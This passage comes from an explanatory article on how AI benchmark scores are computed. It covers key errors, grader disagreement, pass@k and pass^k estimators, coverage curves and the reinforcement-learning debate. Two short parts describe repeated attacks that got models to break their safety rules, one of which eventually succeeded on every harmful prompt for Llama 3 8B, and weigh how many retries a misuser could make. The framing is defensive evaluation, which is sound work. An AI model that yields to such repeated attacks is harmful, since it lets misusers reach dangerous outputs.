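The rules for other numbers are inconsistent. Under the instructions, 100.2 million counts as correct when the key gives a company's earnings as 100 million, but 28.1 million dollars counts as only partially correct when the key gives a profit of 28 million, because it adds detail. A height of 1.75 metres also counts as correct when the key has 1.73, although the instructions require agreement to the last significant figure. The matcher has to decide which example a new response resembles, so its judgement still affects the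 score.

These decisions matter more than usual because of how the test counts them:

$$\text{index} = 100 \times \frac{\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}}{\text{all questions}}$$

If the matcher passed 60 incorrect responses out of 6,000, accuracy would rise by one point and the index by two. At launch, the highest index was 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero.

The key also depends on a model. GPT-5 used authoritative sources to write, filter and revise the questions, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may suit models from the GPT-5 family. Even when a key is applied the same way to every response, the choice and phrasing of the questions can still favour one developer's models.

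A weak matcher can reorder models even when the key stays the same. Ballon and colleagues graded five models' answers to the cleaned version of Omni-MATH twice, once with Omni-Judge, a small model trained for this benchmark, and once with GPT-5 mini. Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place under GPT-5 mini. Mathematicians then examined 100 answers by GPT-5 on which the two matchers disagreed. Leaving out 14 cases where the benchmark itself was at fault, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of them, mostly because it failed to recognise equivalent answers. In one case, the key's answer was

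$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(n+1-i,\; 2i-1)$$

and GPT-5's was $n(n+1)/3$, rounded up to a whole number. The two are equal for every $n$ (for $n = 3$, both give 4), but Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's answer because it looked different.

### A score of 95% when 5% of the key is wrong

Suppose that a key is wrong on 5 of 100 questions and that the grader applies it perfectly. A model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. So does a model that gives the key's wrong answer to all five faulty questions and misses five of the others, although it is right only 90% of the time. If a share $e$ of the key is wrong, an observed score $q$ is compatible with any true share of correct answers $p$ in the range

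$$q - e \le p \le q + e$$

up to the limit of 100%. A model that scores 93% could therefore be better than one that scores 95%. Running the test again does not narrow the range, because the same five entries are wrong every time.

On free-response questions, a strong model will seldom give the same wrong answer as the key. If about 5% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that is right 99% of the time will score about 94%, and errors in the key will cause about five out of every six of its recorded failures. A developer who studied those failures to find the model's weaknesses would mostly find errors in the benchmark.

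A score above 95% on this test would be suspicious. To reach 98%, a model has to give the key's wrong answer to at least three of the five faulty questions. The model might have made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key, or guessed luckily among a few options, but it might also have seen the key. *Are We Done with MMLU?* similarly treats models' success on MMLU's faulty questions as possible evidence that they had memorised the answers.

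## How are scores from repeated attempts calculated?

Even with a sound answer key and a grader that applies it correctly, a score depends on how the evaluator combines several attempts at the same question. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p_i$, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p_i)^k$. On a benchmark of $M$ questions, the chance of at least one success, averaged over the questions, is therefore

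$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Nobody knows the success probabilities, so an evaluator has to estimate pass@k from a limited number of responses. Sampling exactly $k$ responses and checking whether any is correct gives only a yes or no for each question, and the result varies a lot from run to run. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced a steadier method along with Codex, an early OpenAI programming model. They sampled 200 responses to each of 164 programming problems and used all of them to estimate pass@k for $k$ up to 100.

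### Counting the selections that miss

The method calculates how often a random selection of $k$ responses, out of the $n$ sampled, would contain no correct one. Three of the five responses to the pencil question were correct, and the other two gave 398. Of the ten possible pairs of responses, only the pair of 398s contains no correct one. The estimate of pass@2 is therefore 1 − 1/10, or 9/10.

In general, there are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ responses from $n$. If $c$ of the responses are correct, a selection that misses all of them must come entirely from the $n-c$ wrong ones, which leaves $\binom{n-c}{k}$ ways. The estimate for the question is

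$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and the benchmark score is the average over the questions. With 10 responses, 3 of them correct, and $k=5$, there are 252 possible selections, and 21 of them miss. The estimate is $1-21/252$, or 0.917. If fewer than $k$ responses are wrong, no selection can miss and the estimate is 1.

A simpler method is to put the observed success rate, 0.3, straight into the formula for pass@k. This plug-in estimate is $1-0.7^5$, or 0.832. Chen, Tworek and colleagues showed that it is too low on average. It is equivalent to drawing five of the ten responses and putting each back before the next draw, so the same wrong response can come up twice, whereas five real attempts would be five separate chances.

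A single result can't show this bias. If the true success probability is 0.3, the right answer is 0.832, and 0.917 is too high. But the evaluator won't get 3 correct responses out of 10 every time. The next table shows what the two methods give for each possible result at that probability.

| Correct responses out of 10 | Chance of this result | Counting estimate | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
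| 0 | 2.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 12.1% | 0.500 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 23.3% | 0.778 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 26.7% | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 4 | 20.0% | 0.976 | 0.922 |
| 5 | 10.3% | 0.996 | 0.969 |
| 6 or more | 4.7% | 1 | 0.99 or more |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 0.832 | 0.760 |

On average, the counting estimate equals the true value, and the plug-in estimate is 7 points too low. This bias shrinks as $n$ grows, because the observed success rate stays closer to the true one.

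### A weaker model that overtakes

Pass@k can rank two models differently at different values of $k$. Suppose that Model E always solves half the questions on a benchmark and never solves the rest, while Model F has a 0.2 probability of solving each question on each independent attempt. Model E scores 0.5 at every $k$, while Model F scores 0.2 at $k = 1$ and about 0.59 at $k = 4$.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass@4 | pass@10 |
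|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.89 |

Model E is far better for someone who asks once, but Model F is better for someone who can try ten times and recognise a correct answer. This comparison does not settle whether 0.89 shows that Model F has a capability that Model E lacks.

Actual models differ less extremely, but the choice of score can still change the order of models with similar results. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, reports both the mean score and the best of eight, which uses each task's highest-graded trial. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 44.2% to 41.6% on the mean but trails it by 58.3% to 58.4% on the best of eight. The 0.1-point difference isn't evidence that Opus is better, but it means that Astra's 2.6-point lead on the mean doesn't hold on the best of eight. Claude Fable 5.2 is first on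 both measures, with 54.6% and 68.3%.

The best temperature also depends on $k$. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the highest pass@1 and 0.8 the highest pass@100. A higher temperature makes the responses more varied, which helps when only one has to be right. An evaluator who measures both scores at one temperature will therefore usually understate at least one of them.

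### Coverage curves

A coverage curve plots pass@k against the number of attempts. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew such curves for up to 10,000 attempts per question. Their best-known result is on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problem reports from open-source software. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time, which used stronger models, solved 43%.

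Much weaker models showed even larger relative gains. Pythia-160M, a very small model, increased its coverage of competition mathematics problems from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. But no Pythia model solved any of a set of competitive programming problems, regardless of the number of attempts. Errors in an answer key can also limit coverage. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never reached 100% on 128 school mathematics problems because one reference answer was wrong.

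Brown and colleagues found that many of their curves roughly followed

$$\text{pass@}k \approx \exp(a k^{b})$$

where $a$ and $b$ are negative numbers fitted to each model and benchmark. When coverage is high, this means that the remaining failure rate is roughly proportional to a power of $k$, a relationship known as a power law. The fit was poor in some cases, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal mathematics.

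The gap between one attempt and several is still large for recent models. Terminal-Bench tests agents on difficult tasks that they carry out by typing commands into a computer. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) report that going from pass@1 to pass@5 on version 4 adds 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. The three highest scores for this version in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* are 67.2%, 65.2% and 64.1%, so a developer who reported pass@5 without saying so could gain more than the 3.1 points between first and third place.

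The gains also imply a minimum share of tasks that each model solves on some attempts but not others. A task that a model always or never solves adds nothing to the gain, and any other task adds at most about 0.53, when its success probability is about one in three. If the reported gains are accurate, Astra must therefore have mixed results on at least 24% of the tasks, and Fable 5.1 on at least 39%.

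A model with a pass@1 of 95% can gain at most 5 percentage points from retries, so another model's larger gain does not by itself mean that it performs better with retries.

### Why coverage follows a power law

On any one question, the chance that a model has failed every attempt should shrink exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. If each attempt has a 0.5 probability of success, that chance halves each time and is about 0.1% after ten attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, asked how the average failure rate over many questions could fall so much more slowly than the rate on each one.

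The answer lies in the spread of success probabilities. Suppose that, instead of all being 0.5, they are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Pass@1 is still 50%, but the average failure rate after $k$ attempts is now

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

The failure rate is 10% after 9 attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. Cutting it by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many attempts.

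After $k$ attempts, the model has probably solved the questions whose success probability per attempt is well above $1/k$, but probably not those well below it. The remaining failures are mostly questions with probabilities below about $1/k$. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, these questions make up about $1/k$ of the benchmark. Because the model solves the easy questions early, the later part of the curve depends almost entirely on the hardest ones.

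Schaeffer and colleagues proved a general version. If the density of success probabilities near zero behaves like $C p^{\,b-1}$ for some positive $b$ and $C$, then for large $k$

$$1-\text{pass@}k \approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For the even spread, $b$ and $C$ are both 1, and the formula gives $1/k$. A smaller $b$ means more questions with tiny success probabilities and a slower fall in failures. Under mild conditions the reverse also holds, so a power law in the average implies this kind of spread near zero.

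They checked this explanation on Pythia's answers to 128 mathematics problems and on attempts to make several models break their safety rules using 159 harmful prompts. With more attempts, failure on each problem or prompt fell exponentially, while average failure across them usually followed a power law. Llama 3 8B was an exception because the attacks succeeded on every prompt within the permitted number of attempts. There were no very resistant prompts to slow the decline, so average failure fell faster than any power law.

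### All, most or average

*τ-bench* (2024), which tests agents on customer service for shops and airlines, introduced pass^k for uses that require every attempt to succeed. For a question with success probability $p_i$ it is $p_i^k$, and the estimate again comes from counting selections, this time the ones in which every response is correct:

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Both responses are correct in three of the ten possible pairs of pencil responses, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.3. The plug-in estimate, which squares the observed success rate of 0.6, gives 0.36. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that the plug-in estimate of pass^k is too high on average because it can draw the same lucky success several times and count it as repeated success.

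A related mistake is to calculate pass^k from the benchmark's average score. Model E solves the same half of the questions on every attempt, so its pass@1 and pass^3 are both 0.5, but cubing its average score gives $0.5^3 = 0.125$. The evaluator has to calculate pass^k for each question and then take the average.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The tasks come in families of four close variants, and under the strictest measure, a model passes a family only if it succeeds on all four attempts at every variant. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts and averaged 85.8% on this measure. If every attempt had an independent 97% chance of success, a model would pass only about 61% of families. The actual figure is much higher because the failures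 cluster in certain families.

Using pass@k and pass^k together can show what has changed between two versions of a model. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after extra training on business tasks. The training raised the average success rate by 4 to 15 points in each of five business settings, and pass^k also rose. But the two versions did not differ significantly on pass@5 and were almost level on pass@20. The training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

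Another rule, majority vote, takes the most frequent answer and checks it against the key. The result depends on how the wrong answers are distributed as well as on how often the model is right. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time. If no single wrong answer comes up more than 5% of the time, a vote over enough attempts will nearly always be right, but if one wrong answer comes up 30% of the time, a large vote will nearly always be wrong. Majority vote also needs answers that a program can compare, so it suits numbers better than essays. Because it picks an answer without using the key, its score can be far below pass@k.

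The simplest rule is to average accuracy over $n$ runs. This estimates pass@1 for any $n$, and extra runs only make the estimate steadier. The names of software settings can obscure this. For example, the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard gives entrants a command ending in "-k 5", which requests five attempts at each task, but the leading score of 83.4%, with a margin of 2.2 points, is accuracy, not pass@5.

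### A Bayesian version of the average

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, which appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, argue that evaluators should stop ranking models by pass@k. They propose a Bayesian estimate of each success probability. The evaluator starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before the test, and updates it with the results to get a posterior. A uniform prior treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After $c$ correct responses out of $n$, the average of the posterior is

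$$\frac{c+1}{n+2}$$

With a uniform prior, the posterior mean for 3 correct responses out of 10 is 4/12, or 0.333. For 0 out of 10 it is 1/12, which is more sensible than concluding that the model can never succeed. The posterior also gives a credible interval, which is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability. For 3 out of 10, the posterior's standard deviation is 0.13.

If $\bar{a}$ is a model's average accuracy over $n$ runs, averaging the Bayesian estimates over the questions gives

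$$\frac{n\bar{a}+1}{n+2}$$

The Bayesian estimate always rises with $\bar{a}$, so it ranks models in the same order as the plain average if every model has the same number of runs. Otherwise, the order can change. A model that scores 62% on one run gets a Bayesian estimate of 54%, which is lower than the 59.8% for a model that averages 60% over 80 runs. This may be a reasonable penalty for less evidence, but an evaluator should know that it comes from the prior.

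Hariri and colleagues also tested how quickly rankings settle. They ran 11 models 80 times on four sets of mathematics contest problems and counted how many runs it took before the ranking matched the one from all 80 runs and stayed that way. On problems from the HMMT contest, rankings by average accuracy or its Bayesian equivalent settled after about 44 runs, and rankings by the best version of pass@k after about 70. On BrUMO, another contest, they settled after 27 and 49 runs. On the 2025 AIME problems, even rankings by average accuracy did not reliably settle within 80 runs.

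These tests favour the average, because Hariri and colleagues treat the ranking by average over 80 runs as correct. Pass@k measures something else, and in a case like Models E and F, it would disagree with that ranking no matter how many runs there were. But noise also seems to be part of the explanation. In a simulation with known success probabilities, every method eventually reached the same order, and the average reached it sooner. The results are therefore a good argument against using pass@k to find the model with the best pass@1, but not against using it to measure coverage. The plain average gives the same ranking as the Bayesian method, so the Bayesian ranking doesn't settle any faster than one from simple averaging.

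The simulation also shows that detecting a small difference between models can require many runs. Two simulated models had true averages of 60.8% and 62.1% on the same 30 questions. After 80 runs, the better model scored higher about 84% of the time. Raising that to 95% took about 199 runs, or nearly 6,000 responses from each model.

### Forecasting from a few attempts

The counting estimates need at least $k$ responses to each question, which is slow when a single attempt by an agent can take hours. Several recent methods try to forecast pass@k and pass^k from fewer responses. They rely on patterns across the whole benchmark, because a few attempts per question may be enough to estimate how the success probabilities are distributed, even though they are too few to estimate the probability for any one question well.

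Most assume that the probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) used Beta distributions to predict pass@k for large $k$. After fitting the curve to the results from all the questions, the evaluator can calculate both statistics directly:

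$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k=\frac{B(\alpha+k,\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function, a standard integral. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the probabilities are spread evenly and the failure rate is $1/(k+1)$, as before. This is a hierarchical model, since it describes the spread of the questions at one level and the attempts at each question at another.

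*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) models the curve as a mixture of up to four Beta distributions. It uses five attempts per question to estimate pass^60 and the average of pass@1 to pass@60, then compares the results with estimates from 80 attempts. On 3,600 graduate-level questions, the mixture's average error was 1.4 points, against 13.7 for the plug-in method. On two collections of contest mathematics, where each test had only 30 to 53 questions, the errors were 4.8 and 6.6 points, against 12.9 and 14.8. When there were at least $k$ attempts per question, the counting estimates were more accurate than the mixture.

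A smooth curve can fit poorly when a model almost never solves some of the questions. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues found in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, a 2026 workshop paper, that it can help to treat some questions as a separate group with a success probability of zero.

All these forecasts depend on an assumption about how success rates are spread across questions, which the data can't fully test. Suppose a model tries each question once and passes 20% of them. It could be Model F, with a 0.2 chance on every question, or a model that always solves the same fifth and never solves the rest. Pass@10 would be 89% in the first case and 20% in the second, and testing more questions once each would not distinguish the two cases. Singh and Singh (2026) proved in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that the same problem arises for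 any number of attempts. With $n$ attempts per question, the results determine pass@k up to $k=n$, but for larger $k$, different spreads of success rates can produce exactly the same results and different values of pass@k.

They measured the ambiguity using the 10,000 attempts per question published by Brown and colleagues. For four combinations of model and benchmark, they calculated the range of failure rates at $k=1000$ that would be consistent with the results of 16 attempts per question, even if the number of questions were unlimited. The highest rate in each range was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. In the easiest of the four cases, a Llama model had a success probability above 0.2 on all but one of 127 school mathematics problems, and solved the remaining one in 13 of 10,000 attempts. A Beta forecast for this benchmark understated the failure rate at $k=1000$ by a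 factor of at least 85 under one way of estimating the true rate, probably because a smooth curve doesn't represent a single very hard question well.

Tironi and colleagues' good results at $k=60$ are therefore not evidence that a forecast for $k=1000$ would work. An evaluator who publishes such a forecast should say which values come from counting and which from a fitted curve.

### What counts as an attempt

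Every formula in this section assumes that the attempts at a question are independent and have the same success probability. Resampling with the same prompt and settings normally satisfies this assumption. The assumption fails if an agent can find files left over from its previous attempt, or if the software reuses a stored response. In the extreme case, where ten copies of one response count as ten attempts, a success probability of 0.3 gives a counting estimate of pass@5 that averages 0.3 instead of 0.832.

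Changing the prompt or giving feedback between attempts also breaks the assumption, as in the MIT cascade.

Stopping at the first success causes a different problem. Every solved question ends on a success, so the share of attempts that succeeded on each question overestimates its success probability on average. If the true probability is 0.2 and the evaluator always continues until the model succeeds, this share averages 0.40. The share of questions solved within $k$ attempts is still an unbiased estimate of pass@k.

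A cruder error is to count test cases as attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sets $n$ to the number of unit tests for a program and $c$ to the number it passes. A program that passes 4 of 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.976. A program that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.000, because choosing five tests means choosing all of them, including the two it passes. Each program should count as one failed attempt, since it fails some of its tests. The test outcomes also aren't independent, because one bug can cause several failures.

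In a simulated benchmark with three agents and eight attempts per task, this error produced scores of 0.96 to 0.98, when the correct pass@5 was between 0 and 0.125. The size of the error depends on how Jiang and colleagues set up the simulation. They call the error current practice, but they tested an implementation from their own evaluation framework, so it is unclear how many published scores are affected. Their name for the corrected score, "reliability@k", is easy to misread because the score uses the formula for pass@k. An agent that succeeds on four of eight attempts gets a reliability@5 of 1, even though it fails half the time.

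## Does one success in many attempts show a capability?

With ten attempts at each question, Model F scores 89% and Model E scores 50%. If pass@10 measures what a model can do, Model F can do more. A sceptic would reply that ten attempts also make a lucky correct answer more likely. Researchers have argued about this mostly over reinforcement learning, where the number of attempts, $k$, can determine whether training seems to have helped or harmed a model.

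### Potential and luck

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue for a large $k$. An average score describes a model's usual performance and can hide the fact that it solves a problem once in fifty attempts. They therefore count a problem as within a model's potential if any of $k$ responses is right. They want to find the limit of the model's reasoning, whether or not anyone could use it in practice. That limit matters to developers because training can make a rare success common but can do little if the model never succeeds. On some tasks, luck is also an unlikely explanation for a success, since someone typing at random will practically never produce a program that passes a thorough set of unit tests.

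Yue and colleagues accept that $k$, the number of attempts, must have a limit. A program that picked tokens at random would eventually write a correct solution to any problem, so a success probability above zero isn't enough to show a capability. They use values of $k$ such as 128 and 1,024, which are feasible for a laboratory.

When answers are short, a model can succeed by luck in far fewer attempts. On a question with four options, a random guesser misses ten times in a row with probability $0.75^{10}$, or 5.6%, so its pass@10 is 94.4%. Answers on the AIME contest are harder to guess because they are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but a random guesser's score still rises from 0.1% at pass@1 to 64% at pass@1,024.

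In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) tested how many math problems they could solve by guessing common answers without reading the questions. They ranked the answers in the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, by frequency and submitted the $k$ most common ones to every test question. On the same 128 problems that Brown and colleagues had used to measure coverage, 1,000 guesses solved 73%. Pythia-160M's coverage of 57% after 10,000 attempts looks much less impressive by comparison, and the larger Pythia models also did worse than this guessing method.

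To allow for guessing, Yona and colleagues rescale coverage so that the list scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1:

$$\text{normalized coverage} = \frac{C_{\text{model}} - C_{\text{list}}}{1 - C_{\text{list}}}$$

Llama-3-70B solved 97% of the problems with 1,000 responses, which gives $(0.97-0.73)/(1-0.73)$, or 0.89. The Pythia models have negative values.

They suspected that a model either knows an answer or can do little better than guess. To test this, they took ten responses from Llama-3-70B and filled the other 990 attempts with guesses from the list. This combination solved 91% of the problems, and most of the benefit of repeated sampling came early. But 1,000 real responses solved 97%, so the later responses did better than guesses from the list.

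The list never repeats an answer, but a model can, so a model that scores below the list may still know something. Reading the responses is a more direct test. Yona and colleagues read ten correct answers from Pythia-12B and found that the reasoning was wrong in nine. One problem asks how far one of two cyclists riding towards each other has gone when they meet. Pythia-12B reached the equation $10 = 4x$, which gives $x = 2.5$, but it concluded that $x = 5$, which matches the correct answer of 5 miles.

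### What reinforcement learning changes

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts each training problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and the model is updated to make the successful responses more likely. Developers have used RLVR to build reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. Yue and colleagues asked whether RLVR lets a model solve problems that the base model, the version before this training, could not.

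Yue and colleagues compared base and trained versions of models from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA families on mathematics, programming and questions about images, using the same prompts for both versions. The trained models were ahead at $k=1$, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at $k=128$. They also tracked one model during training and found that its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while its pass@256 fell. They concluded that RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

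Lucky answers could explain the base models' lead, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model on 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The base model was therefore doing more than guessing, but these counts are too small and too close to show that it would still be ahead without its lucky answers.

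The reversal itself is well established. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found it in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Chen, Zheng and colleagues also found it in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026). The next table gives their results for GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm.

| Benchmark | Version | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
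|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Base | 64.5% | 90.8% | 96.2% |
| MATH500 | Trained | 77.5% | 88.3% | 93.0% |
| AIME 2025 | Base | 7.4% | 26.4% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025 | Trained | 10.8% | 26.3% | 46.7% |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gap at $k=256$ is two problems. OlympiadBench provides stronger evidence because it has 675 problems. A simpler algorithm called REINFORCE lowered pass@256 on that benchmark from 78.5% to 68.7%.

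### Requiring correct reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied that pass@k was the wrong measure and proposed CoT-Pass@K. This measure counts a response only if its final answer and its chain of thought, the written reasoning that leads to the answer, are both correct.

Requiring sound reasoning as well as a right answer can greatly lower the score when $k$ is large. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly in 1% of its responses, and one in ten of those correct responses has sound reasoning. Its pass@256 on that problem is 92%, but its CoT-Pass@256 is 23%.

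Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR. By ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model and in some cases overtook it, as Yue and colleagues had found. By CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every value of K up to 1,024. AIME is also the test where guessing benefits most from that many attempts. On MATH500 and AMC23, there was little difference, because the base model also found sound solutions within a few attempts. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attributed this to Minerva's physics questions and free-form answers, because the model had been trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

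There were too many solutions to grade by hand, so Wen and colleagues used a model judge with 8 billion parameters to grade the reasoning. They ran it several times on each response, reported results for three ways of combining the verdicts, and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. If the judge sometimes accepts bad reasoning, the true gap would be wider than the reported one, because a large $k$ gives the base model many chances to benefit. The true gap would be narrower if the judge tends to reject sound but untidy reasoning, which a base model may write more often. The size of the gap remains uncertain without the judge's error rates for each model.

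### Problems gained and lost

Chen, Zheng and colleagues explained why pass@256 can fall even if training teaches a model something. During training, their model attempted each problem eight times. If it solved a problem once, its estimated success probability on that problem was 1/8, so its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, $1-(7/8)^{256}$, was already almost 1. Further training could make the model eight times as likely to solve that problem in a single attempt, which a user would notice, but could hardly raise pass@256. It could still lower pass@256 by concentrating the model on a few approaches and making rare solutions to other problems rarer. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

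They then looked for newly solved problems. On three benchmarks, the base model had failed 265 problems in all 256 attempts. After training, the model solved 38 of these at least once. Some of that must be luck, since even an unchanged model would solve a few of them on a second run. If an unchanged model succeeds $c$ times in 512 attempts, the chance that every success falls in the second 256 is

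$$\binom{256}{c} \Big/ \binom{512}{c}$$

That is 50% for one success, 25% for two and 3% for five. Only three of the 38 problems had five or more successes.

The trained model failed every attempt at 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved, including 32 that the base model had solved at least five times. If luck were the only cause, gains and losses with five or more successes should be about equally common. Instead there were 3 gains and 32 losses, so coverage did shrink, and the evidence of new abilities is weak. Chen, Zheng and colleagues note that 11 of the 265 problems reached five successes at one or more of six points during training, but checking at six points makes it more likely that a problem will reach five successes by luck at least once.

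Their better evidence comes from changing the training. They skipped problems that the model already solved in at least half of its attempts and put most weight on those it had never solved. Pass@256 then matched or exceeded the base model's on all four benchmarks, and pass@1 still rose by 2.5 to 12.7 points. The largest gain in pass@256 was on AIME 2025, from 53.3% to 63.3%. That is a gain of only three problems, and they trained each model only once. Still, it seems RLVR doesn't have to shrink coverage.

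The effect may also depend on the task or the stage of training. *Table-R1* (2025) found that RLVR raised pass@k on questions about tables at every $k$ up to 32, although a base model could still overtake the trained model at larger $k$. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that the capability boundary shrinks in one stage of training and expands in another.

Developers of training methods have kept using pass@k. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *AGPO*, treat pass@k at large $k$ as the boundary of a model's reasoning and accept Yue and colleagues' finding that RLVR narrows that boundary. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, use pass@32 to measure how well a model explores, and one of their tests is GPQA Diamond. If they kept that benchmark's usual four options, random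 guessing would score 99.99% on pass@32.

### Existence and rate

A correct number is weak evidence that a model reasoned correctly, but a proof can be checked directly. Once someone has verified it, the theorem is established, whether the model needed one attempt or a million. Proofs and working programs both support claims that something exists, so failed attempts matter only for the resources they used.

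To know how often a model succeeds, we need to know how many problems it was given. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, October 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*). According to *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

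Without knowing that the 372 results came from 4,000 problems, nobody could tell whether to expect a result from the model on the next open problem. The mathematics would be just as impressive if the results had come from 400 problems or from 400,000, but the success rate would be 93% in the first case and 0.09% in the second. The number of manuscripts can't be used in place of the number of problems, since there were nearly two manuscripts per problem.

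The 9% isn't quite a pass@1 either, because it includes partial progress, so the share of problems fully solved may be lower. A single prompt may also involve many attempts, since a model can try and abandon many approaches before it writes up an answer. Anyone repeating the result would need to know how much computing each prompt used.

An existence claim is only as reliable as the check on the result. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. For those papers, the number of attempts doesn't affect whether the result is correct.

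### Who can afford to fail

Safety testers often have good reason to allow many attempts, because someone who wants to misuse a model can retry. If a harmful request succeeds 1% of the time, a tester who tries it ten times has a 90% chance of seeing no success, but someone who tries it 500 times has a 99% chance of at least one. Even 100 failures in a row are compatible with a success probability of almost 3%. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeatedly attacked Llama 3 8B, they eventually succeeded on every prompt.

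The right $k$ for such a test is the number of attempts that someone misusing the model could make and check. An attacker can run malicious code to see whether it works, so a large $k$ and feedback after each failure are both realistic. Someone following instructions for making a dangerous substance may have to spend weeks and money on each attempt, and may not know why it failed. Providers can also block an account after repeated harmful requests, although the attacker may open another.

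A low score after many attempts is still weaker evidence of safety than it looks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured how scores rise as models use more tokens, with and without feedback from the true score. The gains were substantial but varied sharply between benchmarks. According to the paper, a small gain depends on the test procedure, and other tools or ways of using the compute might produce larger gains.

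A correct answer on the ninth attempt doesn't help someone who asks a medical question and acts on the first answer. If many patients each ask once, pass@1 determines how many errors to expect. Pass^k matters when one failure ruins a long series of steps, or when the same task is repeated, as it is for a coding agent that changes a live database every night.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues report results for four attempts at a single question and for all 16 attempts at a family of four variants. Their results show that these measures can differ widely.

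| Model | One question: any of 4 | One question: all 4 | Family: any of 16 | Family: all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.9% | 97.5% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 95.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.6% | 52.6% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

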